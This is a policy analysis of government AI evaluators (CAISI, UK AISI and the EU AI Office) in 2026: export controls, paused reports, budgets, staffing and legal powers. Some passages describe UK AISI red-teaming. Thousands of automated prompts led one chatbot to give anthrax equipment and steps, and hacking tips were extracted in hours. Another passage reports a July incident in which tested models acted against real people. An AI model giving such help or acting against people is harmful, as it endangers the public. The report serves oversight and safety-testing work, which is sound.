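CAISSI may have had more influence on the lifting of the controls. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Both Anthropic and Lutnick wanted to show that the process had worked, and CAISSI has not published its results. Officials imposed the controls either despite a reassuring test or before they had the test result they needed, depending on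 whether CAISSI reached its view of the old safeguards before or after June 12.

An informal request can be enough to delay a model's release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and later approved its wider release.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the export control letter was on "very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that Congress never designed for a publicly available model used over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such restrictions affect companies' compliance and future policy. One developer had only 90 minutes to avoid a shutdown even though it had volunteered its model for testing, which gives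 other developers less reason to expect that cooperation will protect them.

Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set in law and "grounded in technical facts". After the dispute, it promised to assign technical staff to government tests, report significant jailbreaks quickly and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. These promises should give officials more information, but they do not ensure that anyone in government reads a test result before making a decision.

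### The halt to public reports

On June 9, the day Fable came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISSI was to continue testing and sharing results inside government. Some officials objected that the executive order gave a new group work that the center already did.

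On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argues that published findings help outside researchers and developers, and that the center's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also supports the NSA's role and wants it to work with CAISI.

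CAISI was publishing again by July 17, at least about Chinese models. NIST lists reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 published since the halt, along with two guidance documents. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. It is unclear whether officials withdrew the instruction or never meant it to cover Chinese models.

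The list includes no report on an American model since June. Most of CAISI's detailed reports were already about Chinese models and used American ones for comparison, so the change is smaller than it seems. But if the government publishes only the faults of foreign models, readers cannot tell whether American safeguards fail in the same way, and foreign governments will find it easier to dismiss the reports as trade promotion.

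Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, sent Lutnick further questions on August 13, with answers due by September 1. Khanna (2026) asks for the specific reasons for the halt, the deletion of the testing agreements from the department's website and the departures of two directors. He also complains that CAISI's latest evaluations leave out Chinese censorship and propaganda, although under the AI Action Plan it is supposed to research them and publish the results where appropriate. A staff shortage might explain that omission, but fear of helping attackers does not, because knowing that a model repeats party slogans doesn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

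The security argument is stronger for records of successful attacks. But even a detailed table of scores could help a criminal choose a model, and several reports that look harmless separately might together reveal a secret. In the first months of a new testing system, officials could reasonably want to check what was safe to release.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a developer can't correct errors in evidence it hasn't seen. According to Anthropic, the government at first gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, and the company had to work out which report officials were relying on. CAISSI should generally publish the scores and withhold the attack methods, since public scores add little risk when developers already publish results from their own tests.

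### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press reported on November 8, in a story on ABC News, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two unnamed former officials and did not name the office. The arrangement may be part of a plan Reuters relayed in October, under which three of the center's leaders would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

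The events of June are an argument for moving evaluators closer to the president. People with access to the president made the decision within about a day of Jassy's call, and an evaluator in the same building could have told them what the tests had found. The move might also bring the center more money.

Critics told the Associated Press that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also argues that outside interests can sway the administration, which undermines trust in its oversight of AI. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISSI finding. But the concern is reasonable, because Cairncross helped stop CAISSI's reports in June and was one of two officials who would have supervised its leaders under the October plan. Cairncross has since left, so part of that role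 may fall to his interim successor, Jay Clayton.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks.

Under an informal arrangement, evaluators may feel pressure from the White House without having a guaranteed place in its meetings, and nobody outside can see who is allowed to edit a report. CAISI could advise the White House directly and keep control of its findings if two rules were in writing. Its technical staff would sign each report, and the White House would receive the report at the same time as Commerce, with no power to change it. Officials who disagreed could attach their own comments.

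### Lessons from crash testing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which tests cars, has about as little formal independence as CAISI. It belongs to the Transportation Department, and the president can dismiss its administrator at any time. Carmakers certify their own cars, so the agency does not approve them before they go on sale. Similarly, no federal agency licenses AI models.

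The car agency's findings have more effect than CAISI's. It publishes crash ratings from one to five stars, which dealers must display on new cars, so a poor result can reduce a manufacturer's sales. It can also order a recall if it finds a safety defect. CAISI does not regularly publish ratings and has no power over a released model.

Routine publication can survive a long gap in leadership. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had no Senate-confirmed administrator from January 2017 to May 2022, but it kept publishing car safety ratings because the tests followed a public method and people expected the results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no such routine, so officials could stop its reports with one instruction.

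The agency's record also shows the limits of testing. In 2007, one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags were failing to open in some General Motors cars, but the agency decided against it. The company did not begin recalling cars for the underlying fault, a defective ignition switch, until 2014. The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the agency's handling of safety data and its staff training in 2015, too late to help the first victims.

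A second tester, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has been quicker to find gaps. In 2012, it introduced a crash test in which just a front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned one of the top two ratings, although cars like these had generally done well in older tests.

The comparison between car crash testing and AI evaluation has limits. Government testers can buy a car from a dealer, but they need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Publishing a hacking test could also help an attacker, a risk that doesn't arise with crash tests.

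### Which safeguards would help

A role set in law would have made the most difference in June. H.R. 9363 would guarantee the center's director a place in White House discussions. With that place, the director could have asked for a comparison with older models before Lutnick sent his letter. Officials could still have ignored the comparison, but they would have known what it showed. Congress could also require officials to explain in writing why they rejected a finding, and give them up to a week after acting to do so in an emergency.

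Publishing results by default would serve the public better. CAISSI might release a summary within 30 days of a model's launch and a full report within 90 days, with attack methods and secret comparisons in a classified annex. An official who wanted to withhold more would have to sign a written justification, which would expire after 90 days unless renewed. Under that rule, a named official would have had to explain the June halt, and explain it again by early September. Unreleased models would need separate treatment, because a report could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors.

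A fixed term alone would give the director weak protection against dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Congress could also limit the reasons for dismissal, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Courts might treat an adviser with no regulatory power differently. Neither measure would protect the staff. In early June, Trump removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers, according to AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them work at CAISI.

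The Commerce Department's inspector general would have access to drafts and emails when investigating a claim that someone had altered a finding, which might deter crude rewrites. But an investigation can take a year or more, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. Congress can act faster if it receives the reports automatically. Budd and Khanna had to rely on news coverage to learn what was happening at the center, and neither could force an answer alone. A committee that received every assessment, including the classified annex, would notice if the assessments stopped arriving and could issue a subpoena.

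A second evaluator protects against mistakes as well as political pressure. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of serious weaknesses. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of serious weaknesses will be missed by both. But if half of each evaluator's misses come from a gap in tests that both use, that figure rises to about 11%. A second evaluator should therefore build some of its own tests and give its findings to the developer and the government before seeing the first evaluator's results.

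UK AISI already fills part of this role, and US officials cannot order it to stay silent. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, six weeks after the halt. To evaluate an American model before release, though, UK AISI also depends on the developer for access and on US officials for any classified evidence.

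## How the United Kingdom and the European Union built their evaluation bodies

UK AISI, like CAISI, depends on developers to grant access voluntarily, but it has several times CAISI's budget and staff. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, but it has shown little of its testing ability in public.

### What Britain spends

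UK AISI says it is a research organization inside the British government with a budget of £66 million a year. That is about $88 million at the exchange rate implied by *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

Transformer describes the British budget of $88 million as "almost six times" CAISI's. The ratio is 5.9 if CAISI's budget is $15 million, which counts $10 million from Congress and half of the center's technology loan. The Associated Press story on ABC News leaves out the loan and gives a ratio of about eight. The exact ratio without the loan is 8.8, so the reporter probably rounded down or used a slightly lower British figure. Because the loan period is over, the ratio without the loan better reflects the current gap.

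The £360 million in the Times article is the government's total backing for the institute, which would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year. The article unfairly compares this total with the $10 million that CAISI gets for one year.

The gap between UK AISI's budget and CAISI's may soon grow. In October 2026, the British government announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI but did not say over how many years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, the money would raise UK AISI's budget to £106 million (about $141 million) a year, about five times CAISI's budget even if Congress approved the administration's full request for 2027.

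IFP estimates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to UK AISI, which looks too high. The estimate is almost ten times UK AISI's budget, but US federal spending, at about $7 trillion a year, is only about four times Britain's public spending, so matching the share would cost roughly $350 million. Matching Britain's spending per resident would cost about $440 million, since the US population is about five times as large.

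### How UK AISI recruits

UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000). That is almost the same as the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington, so higher pay does not explain why Britain has recruited more easily than the United States. The Star reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty".

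The UK's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. They came from AI companies, universities, nonprofits and the intelligence agencies. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count this recruitment among the institute's main successes and link it to the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent, specialist hiring.

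Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American Harvard graduate who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He would presumably have met CAISI's citizenship requirement. His choice suggests that a team with a strong reputation, early access to models and permission to publish can attract people who would turn down a similar salary elsewhere.

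Even if 100 technical staff all earned the maximum salary, their pay would total £14.5 million before pensions and taxes, or 22% of the institute's budget. The institute also pays for policy and operations staff, and it can draw on more than £15 million for outside research grants.

UK AISI has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, which other researchers also use. The program's value of over £1.5 billion is the total for the machines, not a yearly allowance. The supercomputers are most useful for research and for open-weight models, which the institute can run itself. To test a closed model, it normally needs time on the developer's servers, which it either pays for or gets free.

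Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, had backed Anthropic early on. He sold his stake after joining the institute, when the company was worth far less than the $900 billion it was approaching in May 2026. Few people would give up such a large potential gain, but the sale removed the most obvious reason to doubt the institute's findings about Anthropic.

UK AISI's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May 2026, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute still published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1. It has more than 100 technical staff, so it can keep working when a leader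 leaves, which is harder for a center of CAISI's size.

### Links with intelligence and the prime minister

Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the code-breaking agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives security advice to companies and government departments, so UK AISI has an established way to turn a finding into instructions for defenders. The NCSC and UK AISI published joint guidance on preparing for frontier AI. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that they had also worked on advice to companies and regulators about the Mythos model (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

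These links did not prevent a security failure at UK AISI in July, when models in its tests acted against real people. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that standard measures the NCSC advises, together with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies. The institute has since used the NCSC's advice to strengthen its test systems. An evaluator evidently needs its own security engineers even when another government agency has experts.

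UK AISI can also warn the prime minister directly. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Andy Burnham to warn him about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute published the letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell. The directors considered it possible, though highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read that passage to a parliamentary committee within a day of receiving the letter, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

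Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The directors' access seems to have shaped what the government said about AI, but it has not yet given them any new power over developers.

### The flaws UK AISI has found

The Star reports that UK AISI has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. In one demonstration, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until the team sent it thousands of automated prompts, then produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Staff give the results of such tests to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

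Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the science department's annual report for the claim that "dozens of vulnerabilities" were found before models were released. OpenAI and Anthropic described some of them in the system cards, or safety documents, they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. These disclosures are stronger evidence than the institute's own account, because a company has little reason to exaggerate faults in its product. They do not show how many of the flaws the companies fixed, or how easily an attacker could find a new one.

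In the Lords debate, one member complained that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but did not explain what happened to the findings. Anthropic may have fixed those flaws before release. Nobody outside the company and the institute can easily tell, because UK AISI shares much of its research only with selected government agencies and companies.

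UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, while CISA was still waiting for access.

### What UK AISI cannot do

The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, see how a company trained it or delay its release. A House of Commons committee concluded in November 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagree about safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a right to test models or a power to stop their release.

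The government had earlier promised to give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said only that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He said the institute was already getting core models before release.

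UK AISI's access to new models depends on foreign companies and, increasingly, on the US government. In September 2026 the White House briefly wanted American officials to review new models before UK AISI did. British law could do little about that, since most leading developers are in the United States or China. A legal right of access would probably help most when a company wanted to sell its model in Britain but disliked the test results.

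The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making UK AISI a regulator, because developers could stop trusting it as an independent technical body. The concern is reasonable, since engineers may speak less freely about a model's weaknesses to someone who can impose a fine. But Parliament could create a right of access and have a different body enforce it, so the concern is a better argument for keeping enforcement out of AISI than for having no right of access.

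UK AISI's informal position also makes it less accountable to Parliament. The same Commons committee, under its earlier name, asked to meet the institute in July 2026 and waited almost two months for confirmation, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026).

### The AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, including the most advanced ones. A company must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

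If officials suspect that a company is breaking these rules, they can take increasingly forceful steps:

1. They hold technical talks with the company. The Commission calls these its "first tool of choice".
2. They formally request information and documents.
3. They request access to the model and evaluate it. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.
4. They require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it from the EU market.
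5. They impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. The AI Act's better-known 7% limit applies to banned practices, such as manipulative systems, not to breaches of the rules for general-purpose models.

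The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The EU kept to that date, and reports of a postponement concern the Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI. The EU moved those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* confirms that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

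Unlike a voluntary agreement, the law can bind companies that would rather not cooperate. Its main limit is that its duties apply to models offered in Europe, so it might not cover a company that uses a powerful model only inside its American offices. Such a model can still be dangerous, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

### Staff, contractors and the scientific panel

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The total is a poor measure of testing capacity because it includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI.

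If half of a 40-person unit only tested models, those 20 people could complete about 36 evaluations a year, assuming 24 person-weeks per evaluation and 44 working weeks a year. That is enough to test 12 models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, with one evaluation per area. The real number is likely to be lower because the office also has to read companies' risk assessments, negotiate with them and prepare legal cases. Pour Demain, in a report cited in Lawfare, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

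The EU AI Office hired more slowly than planned. In May 2024, the Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It had about 125 when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described vacancies for a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. By then the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, and the safety unit had hired people from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. As enforcement began, the Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

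A lack of money was probably one cause. Euronews (2024) reported that the EU's budget for 2021–2027 included no additional financing for the office. The Commission planned to transfer 20 people internally and recruit 80 from elsewhere. The EU therefore had to draw on existing budgets for much of the staff needed to enforce a demanding law.

The office is using outside experts to fill some of the gap. In 2025, it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The safety unit still has to judge the contractors' work. The Commission also relies on the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic offered that agency access to Mythos in 2026.

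A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and national authorities. It had met only once when enforcement began. The panel can bring in specialists the office could never employ full time, and the AI Act lets it alert the office to a dangerous model. But part-time advisers cannot replace engineers who spend weeks getting the best performance out of a model.

### Capacity and legal power compared

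| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff for frontier AI | More than 100 | Most of a safety unit of over 40 |
| Access to models | Developers' choice | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Options after a serious finding | Tell the developer, brief ministers, publish | The same, plus required fixes, market restrictions and fines |
| Evidence of testing ability | Published tests, and flaws listed in system cards | Still to be shown |

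Suppose an evaluation finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and the developer disputes the finding. UK AISI could probably produce strong evidence, but the company could release the model anyway. The EU's AI Office could order the company to reduce the risk. The company could then challenge the order in court, where its engineers would look for flaws in the test. If the office had set up the test poorly or misread the transcripts, it could lose the case and have less authority in the next one.

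Legal power therefore increases the need for good testers. This may be why the Commission prefers talks to formal action, although talks are also faster and a sensible first step for any regulator. By early December 2026 the office had held its new powers for only four months, too short to conclude that it cannot use them well.

### What the United States could copy

The United States could adopt much of what made UK AISI successful without a new law. CAISI already pays similar salaries, and it could use UK AISI's free testing software. The administration could let CAISI publish again on American models, fund outside research through it and give it priority on the Energy Department's supercomputers. CAISI and CISA could agree to issue joint guidance whenever a test reveals a new kind of attack. Letting CAISI publish would probably be the most valuable change, since it would help with recruitment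 and public trust and cost almost nothing.

Other advantages depend on British institutions. A government with a majority in the Commons can usually deliver the budget it promises, so UK AISI can plan several years ahead, while CAISI must wait for Congress to fund it each year. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and also advises the public, whereas the United States divides those jobs between the NSA and CISA. Lending staff between the two American agencies could narrow that gap, but they would still have different leaders and priorities.

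UK AISI's access to the prime minister depends on custom and personal trust. It has lasted under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Burnham, who come from two parties, but a later prime minister could end it. An American president could give CAISSI the same access immediately and withdraw it just as quickly. H.R. 9363 would guarantee the center's director a place in White House discussions, which would be more secure than the British arrangement.

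Congress could copy the EU's requirement that developers give notice of an advanced model, its right to test the model, and its fines based on turnover. The United States would have more leverage than the EU because most of the leading developers have their offices, staff and data centers there, whereas the EU's strongest threat is to shut a model out of its market. However, the Commission has long experience of fining large companies under competition law, while CAISI is part of a measurement laboratory that has never imposed penalties. A separate office in the Commerce Department would be better suited to imposing them, with CAISI supplying the evidence.

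Europe's one-year delay between the start of companies' duties and the start of fines is also worth copying, because it gave companies time to adjust and officials time to learn what to ask for. Congress would need to fund the testers at the start of such a delay, since recruiting them and getting them security clearances could easily take the whole year.
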